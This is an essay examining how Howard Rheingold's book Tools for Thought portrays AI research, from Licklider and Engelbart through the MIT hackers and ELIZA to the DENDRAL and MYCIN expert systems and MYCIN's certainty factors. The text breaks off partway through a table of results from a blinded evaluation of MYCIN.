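# Howard Rheingold on artificial intelligence research and expert systems

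## The book and the tradition of computers as aids to thought

*Tools for Thought: The People and Ideas of the Next Computer Revolution*, published by Simon & Schuster in 1985, is a history of computing by the American writer Howard Rheingold. Rheingold (1985) describes a small minority of researchers who wanted computers to help people think, at a time when most of the profession used them for payrolls, census tables and mathematics. The book also includes the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem, playing chess or diagnosing a disease.

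The first group's aim is usually called augmentation, or intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people better at thinking and solving problems. Rheingold says AI's founders had a different aim, to build machines that would do the thinking in place of people. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider proposed human-computer symbiosis, a partnership so close that person and machine think together, each doing what it does best.

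### How Rheingold came to write it

Rheingold had no training in computer science. In 1982 he joined the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organisation for the study of consciousness, where he helped the futurist Willis Harman write *Higher Creativity* (1984). A board member bought the institute a personal computer, which ended up in a dry redwood hot tub in the basement. In *thinking about thinking about*, Rheingold (1998) recalled using WordStar, an early word processor, there after ten years of retyping drafts on a typewriter. This was when he first experienced the computer as what he called a mind-amplifier.

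An old *Scientific American* article by the computer scientist Alan Kay then led him to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), whose researchers were already using networked personal computers with windows, icons and a mouse. In 1983 he talked PARC into hiring him to help its scientists write articles. He would ask a scientist to explain the work, turn the transcript into a draft, and go back to the scientist for corrections.

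He wrote the book in much the same way, combining long interviews with his subjects' published papers. He interviewed Kay, Licklider, the research manager Robert Taylor in Taylor's PARC office, and Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who had been working on "augmenting" human intellect since the early 1950s. Much later, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 61*, he said that meeting Engelbart had changed the direction of his life, and that electronics had never interested him as much as the mind did.

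So Rheingold learned the field mostly from people on the augmentation side, which probably influenced what he wrote about AI. It is harder to tell how much he spoke to AI researchers. In his acknowledgements he thanks Engelbart, Taylor and Avron Barr, a young builder of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to problems in one narrow field), but none of AI's founders. The list is weak evidence of whom he spoke to, because it also omits Kay, whom he certainly interviewed.

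MIT Press published a revised edition in April 2000, with a new subtitle, *The History and Future of Mind-Expanding Technology*, and an added chapter of interviews from 1999 with Engelbart, Taylor, Kay, Barr and the designer Brenda Laurel. The 1985 text went out of print, the rights reverted to Rheingold, and he let it circulate free online. He calls the book "retrospective futurism" because he wrote it in the early 1980s to try to foresee the mid-1990s. In the original chapters, "today" means about 1983 or 1984.

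### Patriarchs, pioneers and infonauts

Rheingold divides the people he writes about into three generations. The patriarchs are the mathematicians and logicians whose ideas made the computer possible: Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace, George Boole, Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon. The pioneers, Licklider, Engelbart, Taylor and Kay, turned the computer into something a person could work with directly. The infonauts are the younger researchers of the early 1980s. He profiles three of them: Barr, Laurel and Ted Nelson, who had spent years designing a worldwide electronic library. A 2021 overview, also titled *Tools for Thought*, describes the patriarchs and pioneers as well chosen and the infonauts as more questionable, though it grants that in the early 1980s their work probably looked like a good sign of what was coming.

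The book has fourteen chapters, and Rheingold discusses AI mainly in three. He gives no chapter to John McCarthy or Marvin Minsky, the leading AI researchers at MIT, or to Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford built some of the best-known expert systems. Chapter 7 is about Licklider. Chapter 8 is about Project MAC, the MIT computing project that housed both AI and time-sharing research, and Rheingold tells part of its story through David Rodman, a teenage dropout who hung around the machines and later sold database software. Chapter 13 covers expert systems and focuses on Barr, who was then in his mid-thirties and just starting his career.

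Rheingold first mentions the founders of artificial intelligence to contrast them with Licklider, who wanted a machine to take over his clerical work. He writes that they "were more interested in replacing the scientist than the scientist's file clerk," but gives no source for this. A few pages later, he describes them meeting at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 to define their field, and says that from then on they talked about a distant future in which machines would surpass human intelligence. Licklider, he writes, cared more about what computers and people could do together in the shorter term.

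### Licklider's working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider was at MIT studying how people hear, and his mathematical models had become too complex to work out by hand. He looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work, found none, and began recording how he spent his own time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on "getting into a position to think", to decide or to learn something.

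One of his examples concerns six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also found, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

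Licklider observed only himself, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. His record also cannot show that a computer would have saved him those hours. It does support his narrower point that he spent most of his "thinking" time searching, calculating and plotting, which machines could in principle do better. Rheingold retells the episode closely but exaggerates somewhat. In chapter 7, the graphs that took Licklider "hours" to plot take days.

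### What symbiosis was supposed to be

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. Only one insect pollinates the fig tree, and its larvae live and feed inside the fig, so neither can do without the other. He wanted people and computers to depend on each other in a similar way, and he distinguished this from two existing arrangements. In one, the machine merely extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and leave the rest to human operators.

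He divided the work according to the abilities of people and computers. People are slow and error-prone but flexible, and can change their plan as new information arrives. The computers of 1960 were fast and accurate, but could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time and followed a program fixed in advance. In the partnership, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also step in when something very improbable happened or when the program had no suitable routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions.

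Licklider allowed some overlap between the roles of people and computers. He expected the computer to make elementary evaluations of proposed actions wherever there was enough basis for a statistical analysis. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in "a clearly secondary status". He wrote that people would set the goals, "at least in the early years."

Licklider wanted this partnership to include the stage at which someone is still working out what the problem is. Programmers in 1960 had to foresee every alternative, and a user might wait days for a result. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander would spend a day stating the problem and another with a programmer, then receive a twenty-foot sheet of numbers the following week, after the battle was over. Working with a computer as one works with a colleague required a machine that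 answered at once, and such a machine cost far too much for one person. His solution was time-sharing, in which many people use one computer interactively at the same time. In the early 1960s he got the chance to fund it as head of the computing office at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people then considered its own. He pointed out that a plane geometry program was already proving theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and making similar mistakes. To avoid arguing with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", a phrase that includes him among them, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future.

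Licklider therefore argued for symbiosis as a partnership for the interim, before machines could do much thinking on their own. An Air Force study group had estimated that they would not do much of military significance alone until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history. His concession that the partnership might be temporary puts him closer to the AI founders than Rheingold does in chapter 7. He could agree with them about where machines were heading and still disagree about what to build in 1960.

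### Engelbart and the memo

Engelbart started from the world's problems, which he believed were growing faster than people's ability to handle them. In 1945, as a navy radar technician waiting in the Philippines for a ship home, he had read an article by Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, about the memex, a desk-sized memory aid. By 1951 he was designing systems of his own. In 1962 he finished the paper that set out his theory, and he published it the next year.

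Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. The person might find an answer faster, find a better one, or solve a problem they previously could not. He listed four means cultures already use to do this: artifacts (physical tools, including tools for handling symbols), language, methodology and training. Someone from a culture without cars or libraries has the same inborn abilities as a city-dweller, but cannot drive through traffic or request a book until someone teaches them how. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, concepts and methods.

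Engelbart used the example of an office memo to explain how a change in one part affects the rest. Writing a memo involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these steps consists of smaller processes, down to the pencil stroke. The memo is also a step in something larger, such as organising a committee or changing a policy. He called the full set of such abilities, built on one another, a hierarchy.

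Engelbart imagined a typewriter that prints each character with an invisible code, so that when the writer runs a hand-held stylus along a line of old text, the machine types it out again. Besides saving some typing, this lets the writer assemble a trial draft from pieces of earlier ones. A first draft can then be a free outpouring of thoughts in any order, because reordering it is quick. The writer can manage a more complicated argument, and it becomes worth keeping special files to draw on, which in turn permits more elaborate ways of working. Skills higher in the hierarchy reorganise around the new tool, and a new way of working at the top can also make use of a low-level ability that had been idle.

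In chapter 9 Rheingold calls Engelbart's example a description of the word processor. That fits what the machine does, though it works with ink and paper and has no screen. Engelbart presented it as an apparently minor advance and put the digital computer among the "more radical innovations".

Rheingold thinks the memo shows why Engelbart spoke of "augmentation" rather than the more common "automation". A machine that only automates typing lets the writer do the same job faster, but Engelbart cared about what the writer could then do differently. In the copy of chapter 9 on Rheingold's own pages, the sentence about the two words is garbled and reads as if Engelbart preferred "augmentation" to "the more widespread word augmentation". Another online copy has "automation" in the second place, which is plainly what Rheingold meant.

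The memo is a thought experiment. Engelbart called his framework tentative and wrote that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of such a system, so progress would need experiments. ARPA funded them from 1964, offering about a million dollars at the start for a time-sharing computer and half a million a year for research. Rheingold's own experience with WordStar suggests one limit. Looking back in 1998, he compared a word processor to a carpenter's power saw, which opens up new possibilities for someone who already has some grasp of the craft. For a poor writer, he said, it only augments the typing and may muddle the prose. Engelbart had allowed for this by including training among his four means.

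### Chapter 1 on replacing the mind

Rheingold writes in chapter 1 that the human mind will not be replaced by a machine, "at least not in the foreseeable future". He later adds that, for the immediate future, whether machines can become intelligent matters less than learning to deal with a device that can become whatever people clearly imagine it to be.

His reason comes from Turing's universal machine, a mathematical description of a machine that can simulate any other. Once engineers have built a general-purpose computer, Rheingold argues, its development depends on what tasks people can think of giving it, so the limits of the technology lie "not in the hardware but in our minds." This is a reason to pay attention to users, but it doesn't settle whether computers could replace people, since a machine that can imitate any other machine might also imitate a thinking one. Rheingold does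 not claim that this is impossible. He limits both of his statements to a period of time, as Licklider did in his forecast, but doesn't say how many years either period will last.

Rheingold also wanted computers to become more intelligent. In the same chapter, he looks forward to jargon disappearing as machines and their programs "grow more intelligent", and complains that a computer that is hard to use is "too dumb to understand what you want." A program that understood what its user wanted would need much of what the AI laboratories were trying to build.

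## How the book portrays McCarthy, Minsky and the MIT laboratory

In chapter 7, Rheingold considers who might have built the tool Licklider wanted. He writes that no respectable computer scientist of the late 1950s would have dared to suggest redesigning computers so that scientists could keep track of data and build models with them. A few people were wild enough to suggest it, "especially the young MIT computer mavericks" who were founding AI, but he supposes that they may have found it too obvious and trivial to bother with. He ends the passage with his line about the scientist and the file clerk, adding that they were more interested in replacing the scientist anyway.

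Rheingold guesses at what the founders thought of Licklider's tool, then states flatly what they wanted instead. He also counts them among the few people capable of imagining the tool. A little later, he has Licklider leave chess-playing and language-translating machines to "the AI fellows" because Licklider needed "an intelligent assistant." The translating machine is an odd example because, although it might put a translator out of work, it would be a sort of assistant to a scientist who wanted to read a Russian journal.

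### From Bell Laboratories to Dartmouth

In chapter 6, on Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, Rheingold (1985) writes that Shannon hired Minsky and McCarthy as temporary assistants at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, in the summer of 1953. Shannon had long suspected that software could simulate some parts of human thinking. Rheingold describes his assistants as "blatant believers" who were "out to build an intelligence, and didn't mind saying so."

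In 1956 the three of them, with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, sponsored the Dartmouth conference. McCarthy began calling the new field "artificial intelligence" around then. Most of the participants had come to make plans, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, brought a working program. The Logic Theorist, which they had written with Cliff Shaw, could prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

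Chapter 6 offers little evidence that the founders wanted to replace people, beyond a program that proves theorems, which is part of a mathematician's job. But they could want to build an intelligence without wanting to replace anyone with it. Their 1955 conference proposal started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence once someone had described it precisely enough. That conjecture leaves open who would use the machine and what for.

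Rheingold also applies the charge selectively. He seems to admire in Turing and Shannon, two of his patriarchs, the ambition he holds against McCarthy and Minsky. In chapter 1 he credits Turing with creating the field of artificial intelligence, and Shannon kept reminding the engineers planning the first digital computers that they were taking a first step towards it. In the chapter on Norbert Wiener, Rheingold mentions "the first AI researchers" in passing without naming them.

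### The boy in Building 26

By chapter 8, McCarthy and Minsky are running research at MIT, and Rheingold (1985) shows them mostly from the viewpoint of a boy, David Rodman, whose father worked in the medical school. When he was ten, Rodman was wandering the halls and tried the door of a room in Building 26. Inside, young programmers were eating candy bars and playing Spacewar, a game in which rockets shoot at each other on a screen. They called themselves hackers, which then meant people who made computers do things the manufacturers had never expected. They let him sit at a keyboard, and later gave him small programming jobs and showed him LISP, a new programming language.

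Rheingold presents McCarthy as the inventor of LISP and "one of the project's founders", and Minsky as the hackers' patron, who let the boy use his password after Minsky's secretary took a liking to the boy. Rheingold is mainly interested in the hackers, who write the programs while the two men direct the projects. He writes more about the hackers' diet than about LISP, which he describes only as a language for AI programmers. LISP works on lists of symbols, which can stand for words or logical statements as easily as for numbers. A LISP program is itself a list, so one program can write or alter another. These features suited people trying to program reasoning. Rheingold covers Minsky's own research, on how minds and machines represent knowledge, in one clause in chapter 6.

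Rheingold writes that Rodman walked in on Project MAC in 1960, but the project began in 1963. The date also conflicts with Rheingold's own account, because he says Licklider set up and funded the project, and in chapter 7 Licklider doesn't reach the Pentagon until October 1962. Rodman probably met the programmers before the project existed. That would fit chapter 7, which describes the hackers of Building 26 as people who "later became the legendary core of Project MAC". Rheingold first met Rodman in the early 1980s, at a computer convention in Las Vegas, so the opening scene depends on a memory about twenty years old.

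### MacHack against Dreyfus

In chapter 6, Rheingold explains why AI researchers cared about chess. In 1950 Shannon estimated that a typical game has about 10^120 possible variations, far too many for any computer to examine one by one, so a good chess program would need a shortcut. Turing and Shannon suspected that the shortcut would also be a clue to how brains solve all sorts of problems.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent a few months at RAND in the summer of 1965 and wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the field's progress was illusory and that its goal was a delusion. Arthur Samuel of IBM had recently written a decent checkers program. According to Rheingold, Dreyfus thought that calling this a step towards humanlike intelligence was like saying that an ape climbing a tree was on its way to the moon. Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could build a chess program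 of any significance. He pointed out that in 1957 Simon had predicted an unbeatable one within ten years, and that period was nearly over.

Richard Greenblatt, the most admired of the hackers, was determined to write a chess program that could beat a human. Minsky, his thesis adviser, tried to discourage him, saying there was little hope of progress in chess, a surprisingly cautious view for a blatant believer in AI. Greenblatt wrote MacHack anyway, and Rodman contributed a small routine to an early version. In 1967 Seymour Papert, then codirector of MAC, manoeuvred Dreyfus into a public match against MacHack. The hackers saw Dreyfus as a threat to their funding and were afraid of losing their terminals. MacHack won what Rodman and other witnesses remembered as a close, unpredictable game.

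The bulletin of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported the result under a headline from Dreyfus's paper, "A Ten-Year-Old Can Beat the Machine". The editors added the subheading "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus." They thought the match had made a fool of the field's chief critic. In his book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus admitted that he had lost the match but called himself "a rank amateur", and suggested that AI workers had produced a reasonably competent program only because he had embarrassed them.

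The match settled less than the hackers thought. It counted against Dreyfus's doubts about chess, if he held them as strongly as Rheingold reports, but it didn't weaken his argument about the ape. Dreyfus already knew that a program could play a decent game of checkers, and he denied that this was progress towards a mind. To answer him, someone would have had to show that MacHack chose its moves by a method that would also work on other problems. Rheingold mentions Greenblatt's technical paper about the program but doesn't explain how it chose a move. By the end of Simon's ten years, a program could beat an amateur, but no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

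### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum came to MIT in 1963 from General Electric, where he had worked on a project to computerise Bank of America. Between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. He named it after the heroine of *Pygmalion* because he could teach it to "speak" better and better.

ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the person had typed and applied a rule attached to that word. A script supplied the keywords and rules, so changing the script changed the program's role. Weizenbaum wrote the most famous script, DOCTOR, with help from Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist from Stanford. DOCTOR imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum thought this kind of therapist was relatively easy to imitate.

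Rheingold reprints part of a sample conversation in which a young woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. The program repeats her sentence, changing "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". When she adds that he says she is depressed, the program puts the word "depressed" into a ready-made expression of sympathy. Another reply is a request for a specific example, which would fit almost anything she might have typed. The program could produce these replies without any information about what a boyfriend or depression is.

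Weizenbaum was alarmed when people who should have known better began having serious conversations with ELIZA about their lives. His own secretary did so, and others wanted time alone with the machine to tell it intimate things. He was more disturbed that Colby and others thought computers might soon provide "automatic psychotherapy", an idea he called "obscene." The anecdotes about users don't show how many people ELIZA fooled or for how long, but they were enough to change Weizenbaum's mind about the whole enterprise. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned that society would have to decide what computers ought and ought not to do.

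Automatic psychotherapy is the closest thing in chapter 8 to the replacement that Rheingold writes about in chapter 7, though he doesn't connect the two. He attributes the idea to Colby and unnamed others, and portrays a computer scientist from the MIT laboratory as objecting to it. He declines to discuss Weizenbaum's ethical argument at length, and gives much more space to another of Weizenbaum's complaints, that hackers were compulsive programmers who played with computers when they should have been solving problems.

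Minsky defended the hackers and thought society should make the same allowances for them as for artists. Rheingold plainly sympathizes with Minsky. His example is Rodman, who had dropped out, taken LSD and gone on to run a software company, but one success isn't much evidence about the rest of the laboratory.

### Project MAC's two names

"MAC" officially stood for both "machine-aided cognition" and "multi-access computing", the second being another term for time-sharing. The hackers had their own versions, including "Maniacs And Clowns". Rheingold writes that the official ambiguity was deliberate, because AI research and the design of computer systems "had not yet parted ways". "Machine-aided cognition" is an odd name for a project that aimed to replace the scientist, though it describes Licklider's goal well.

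The two fields had a practical reason to cooperate. Without time-sharing, results took hours or days to come back, so each error took a long time to find. AI researchers wrote very complicated programs, so they stood to gain from working with the machine directly. MIT had two time-sharing projects. The more staid one was the Compatible Time-Sharing System. The hackers called theirs the Incompatible Time-sharing System, and according to Rheingold they didn't care whether outsiders found it easy to use. They wanted to use it themselves, so they built it in record time.

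In chapter 7 Rheingold calls MAC "the single node" in ARPA's research network where AI and systems design still cooperated. But in chapter 10 Robert Taylor, who later ran the ARPA office, tells Rheingold that people in each of the time-sharing communities were doing several kinds of computer research, and he lists AI first.

Rheingold writes that by the end of the ARPA years, AI researchers and systems designers "were no longer on the same track." He doesn't give a precise date or explain why they separated. The separation can't have been complete. In chapter 10, Rheingold mentions AI programmers on the staff at PARC, and some of the Alto personal computers that PARC designed went to associates at the Stanford AI laboratory, which McCarthy had left MIT to run.

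Rheingold doesn't blame AI for Engelbart's troubles either, although the same ARPA office funded Engelbart's laboratory and the AI groups. He names no AI researcher in his main account of Engelbart, in chapter 9. He describes a staff worn out by relearning their own system every few months, and a conservative institute uneasy about hackers and the counterculture. Some of the best recruits left for PARC, where they could design a computer for one person instead of a shared one. ARPA dropped the laboratory in 1975. The staff shrank from thirty-five to a dozen and eventually to Engelbart alone, and in 1977 the institute sold the system to Tymshare, a computer services company. Competition with AI for funds may have played a part, but Rheingold offers no evidence of it.

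### What the founders built for people to use

McCarthy and Minsky were early users of interactive computers. In chapter 7 Rheingold has them working with a relatively small and cheap machine, the PDP-1, "in ways computers weren't usually used". Licklider had access to another PDP-1 at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Ed Fredkin, whom Rheingold later lists among the AI pioneers at MAC, helped set it up so that Licklider could work with it directly. McCarthy had also proposed time-sharing for MIT in a 1959 memo. When Rheingold describes ARPA's support for the work in Cambridge, he credits the work only to "AI researchers" with "their own approach". His charge may fairly describe what the founders eventually hoped to build, but it poorly describes how they and their colleagues spent the 1960s.

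It is even harder to reconcile with LOGO, a programming language for children. In the late 1960s Minsky codirected MIT's AI research project with Papert, a mathematician who had spent five years in Switzerland with the psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that children learn by forming theories about the world and testing them. With colleagues at MIT and Bolt, Beranek and Newman, Papert designed LOGO so that children could do this on a computer. The LOGO group wanted the student to program the computer rather than be programmed by it. From 1968, children between eight and twelve wrote programs to steer a "turtle", a small robot that drew patterns with a pen. When a drawing came out wrong, they looked for the bug in their instructions and tried again.

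Papert believed that children who learned to debug a program would get better at learning other things. Rheingold repeats this as fact, without measurements to support it. He tells the story in chapter 11 because LOGO influenced Alan Kay, who wanted to build a personal computer for children, and he presents Minsky and Papert as important influences on Kay's research. Minsky ran the laboratory with Papert, and the biographical note to his *Smart Machines* (1996) lists him as a cofounder of Logo Computer Systems, Inc.

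## Expert systems as the book explains them, and what the record shows

Chapter 13 moves from MIT to Stanford, where Edward Feigenbaum's group had written programs that could do part of a chemist's or a doctor's job. Rheingold opens with a six-year-old girl in a coma in a small town in the Southwest. Her doctors consult an expert in Palo Alto over a telephone line, which he later reveals to be MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. After two questions, the program helps them narrow down the infection, and the girl recovers.

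Rheingold admits that he made up the story of the rescue and that MYCIN was still strictly experimental, but he says the dialogue comes from a real consultation. The two questions appear in almost the same words in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, where the patient is a 34-year-old man whose treatment did not involve MYCIN. Doctors probably got the same questions about other patients, so Rheingold may have quoted a different session.

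Rheingold divides an expert system into three parts: knowledge about one field, rules for making decisions with it, and a way to answer questions about the program's reasoning. The builders divided it slightly differently, putting the specialists' rules in the knowledge base with the facts and calling the program that applied the rules the inference engine.

### Too many branches

Rheingold uses a tree to explain the need for such rules. If a program has two options at each step, it faces two branches after one step, four after two and eight after three. With three options, the numbers are 3, 9 and 27. Even with two options, sixty-four steps produce about 18 billion billion branches, so a program that checks every possibility soon runs out of time.

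A specialist ignores most of the branches. A doctor who knows that a patient caught meningitis in hospital will think of a few likely bacteria first. Such a rule of thumb, or heuristic, can be wrong, but it makes the problem small enough to solve. MYCIN, by contrast, tried all the rules bearing on a question, in numerical order, as William Clancey, who worked on the project, explains in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). This was practical because the specialists had already reduced medicine to a few hundred rules.

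Rheingold's main example is chess, where he thought brute-force calculation had failed for mathematical reasons more than technological ones. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer that relied on very fast search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It did not examine every possible game, so Rheingold's arithmetic still holds. But the match showed that a machine could win at chess without whatever separates human knowledge from calculation, which he had called the field's "missing link".

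### DENDRAL

In the mid-1960s, according to Rheingold, Feigenbaum wanted to find out how much a program could know, and decided to build an artificial expert. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested a problem from chemistry. They began work on DENDRAL in 1965 with Bruce Buchanan, whom Rheingold calls a software expert, and the chemist Carl Djerassi. (Rheingold makes Djerassi a Nobel laureate, which he never was.)

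A chemist with an unknown compound can put a sample in a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. The chemist then has to work out the structure of the whole molecule from the fragments. Knowing which atoms it contains is not enough, because the same atoms can be arranged in different ways. Two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen can form either ethanol or dimethyl ether, and larger molecules have far more possible arrangements.

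DENDRAL generated candidate structures that obeyed the rules of chemical bonding, and used chemists' knowledge to leave out unlikely ones. It then compared the actual data with the fragments each remaining candidate should produce, and looked for the best fit. Rheingold describes this as finding a "structure in a haystack". He also says that chemists used DENDRAL to design and synthesise new compounds, but its task was to identify a compound's structure. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, separately lists three programs for planning syntheses.

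Rheingold's history of DENDRAL is a little too neat. In his foreword to a 1984 book on MYCIN, Allen Newell, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, recalls that DENDRAL began as a study of scientific induction and that people only gradually came to see it as an expert system. The early program also lacked the clearly separated parts Rheingold describes. Buchanan remembers the first systems as collections of "algorithms and tricks", and says the work on them taught researchers to keep the knowledge separate from the methods.

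Rheingold also writes that DENDRAL grew out of work at MIT ("MAC, actually") on programs for higher mathematics. He probably confused DENDRAL with MACSYMA, a program for symbolic mathematics. Newell traces MACSYMA to Joel Moses's 1967 MIT dissertation, two years after DENDRAL began at Stanford. Newell connects DENDRAL with older problem-solving programs because it also searched a large space of possibilities, but this similarity doesn't mean that it originated at MIT.

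### Getting the knowledge out of the expert

DENDRAL's builders also had to get knowledge out of chemists, who often couldn't say how they reached their conclusions. Rheingold describes the solution in an earlier essay, *Computers as sages*. The builders interviewed experts and wrote down what they could as rules. They ran the program on a problem, showed an expert the result, and asked where it had gone wrong and why. Then they changed the rules and tried again until the expert accepted the answers.

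This is called knowledge engineering. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the same 1984 book, Feigenbaum probably coined the term, adapting the British researcher Donald Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering".

Building a knowledge base was slow. Michie estimated that his system gained about two rules a week, once people had found and corrected the errors. MYCIN's developers took two years to build and debug its knowledge base, which had about 450 rules by 1981. Buchanan concluded that an expert system could cover only a narrow part of a field. He also recommended putting one specialist in charge of the knowledge base, because neither a program nor a knowledge engineer could catch the subtler contradictions between experts.

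### How MYCIN weighed evidence

MYCIN's specialists rarely spoke with certainty. They said that a finding "suggests" a cause or "lends credence to" it, so Edward Shortliffe, who developed the program, and his colleagues attached a number to each conclusion.

Such numbers appear in a longer dialogue that Rheingold reprints in the essay. MYCIN prompts the user to say whether a patient's meningitis is hospital-acquired, and the user asks why. The program replies that it has already established that the infection is bacterial meningitis, the stain of the spinal fluid showed no organisms, neurosurgery is not relevant, and the patient is more than ten days old. According to the reply, if the patient also caught the infection in hospital, there is evidence for *E. coli* (75), a staphylococcus (3) and *Pseudomonas* (5).

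The decimal points are missing from the essay. In the *Annotated Typescript*, the same rule gives *E. coli* .75 and the staphylococcus .3. A reader of the essay would think the evidence for *E. coli* was twenty-five times as strong as the evidence for the staphylococcus, rather than two and a half times.

The number is called a certainty factor. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion, so 0.75 does not mean a 75 per cent chance of *E. coli*. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as

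*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

A second MYCIN rule, which Clancey reprints, gives *E. coli* 0.40 if the patient is also taking corticosteroids, which can weaken the body's defences. When both rules apply, the first leaves a gap of 0.25 below full certainty and the second closes 40 per cent of it, so the total is 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.85. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, gives the same formula. Heckerman (2016) also gives it in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, and combines 0.5 and 0.9 to get 0.95.

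In the real consultation, the hospital rule brought the certainty of *E. coli* to .74, and a second rule raised it to .93. The first figure is probably .74 instead of .75 because MYCIN was only .98 certain that the infection was bacterial. It multiplied a rule's certainty by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition, and 0.75 × 0.98 is 0.735.

The formula is easy to use but treats every piece of evidence as if it were independent. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died after the Chernobyl disaster. The three reports should count for less if they all come from one source, but certainty factors combine them the same way whether they do or not. The same problem could affect the two rules for *E. coli*, since hospital patients may be more likely than others to be taking steroids. Weak evidence also accumulates quickly. Ten rules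 worth 0.2 each would give a total of about 0.89.

The numbers also reflected considerations other than belief. MYCIN's developers gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Shortliffe described several of the method's weaknesses in an internal memo in January 1976 and proposed alternatives. The group kept the method, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program was making good decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more.

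### What "WHY?" could explain

MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To identify the organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about organisms, then tried to establish their conditions by using further rules or asking the user. When the user typed "WHY", MYCIN printed the rule that had led to the current question and the conditions it had already established. Typing "WHY" again moved one step further up the chain of rules.

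In the typescript, for example, one of MYCIN's questions is whether the patient has been burned. The first "WHY" brings up the rule that burns are evidence for *Pseudomonas*. The second brings up the rule that the program must consider possible organisms before choosing a drug. The user could also type "HOW" to trace the reasoning in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the user did this for the conclusion that the patient was more than ten days old, MYCIN cited the patient's age, which the user had entered as 34.

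These explanations let a doctor check the program's steps, which was an advantage over a program that only gave an answer. They could not justify the rules themselves. Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules in a program called GUIDON, which Rheingold lists among the expert systems then in use. The explanations could show that steroids were evidence for *E. coli*, but not why, because nobody had given MYCIN the medical reason. They also couldn't show why MYCIN checked for meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because only the person who wrote the rule knew the reason for that order. Clancey found it "completely surprising" how little the explanations helped a student. His finding is awkward for Barr's idea of transfer of expertise, which includes teaching.

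### EMYCIN and Meta-DENDRAL

Because MYCIN's medical rules were separate from its inference engine, the Stanford group could remove the rules and keep the rest, which they called EMYCIN. A builder could add rules about another subject and use the same machinery for reasoning and explanation. Researchers at Stanford and Pacific Medical Center used it to make PUFF, which helped diagnose lung disorders. EMYCIN saved them the programming, but they still had to interview lung specialists to collect the rules.

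In the book, Rheingold describes EMYCIN as an expert system for people whose expertise is in building expert systems. In the essay, he writes nearly the same sentence about Meta-DENDRAL and wrongly claims that one could build systems such as MYCIN with it. Meta-DENDRAL used the spectra of known compounds to learn rules about how molecules break up. It automated some of the knowledge-gathering for one branch of chemistry and was not a general tool. Rheingold seems to have noticed the mistake, because in the book he makes the claim about EMYCIN instead. His wording is still misleading, because EMYCIN had no expertise of its own in building expert systems.

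### The blinded test

The best evidence for MYCIN comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each recommended drugs for every case from the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

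Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
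| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
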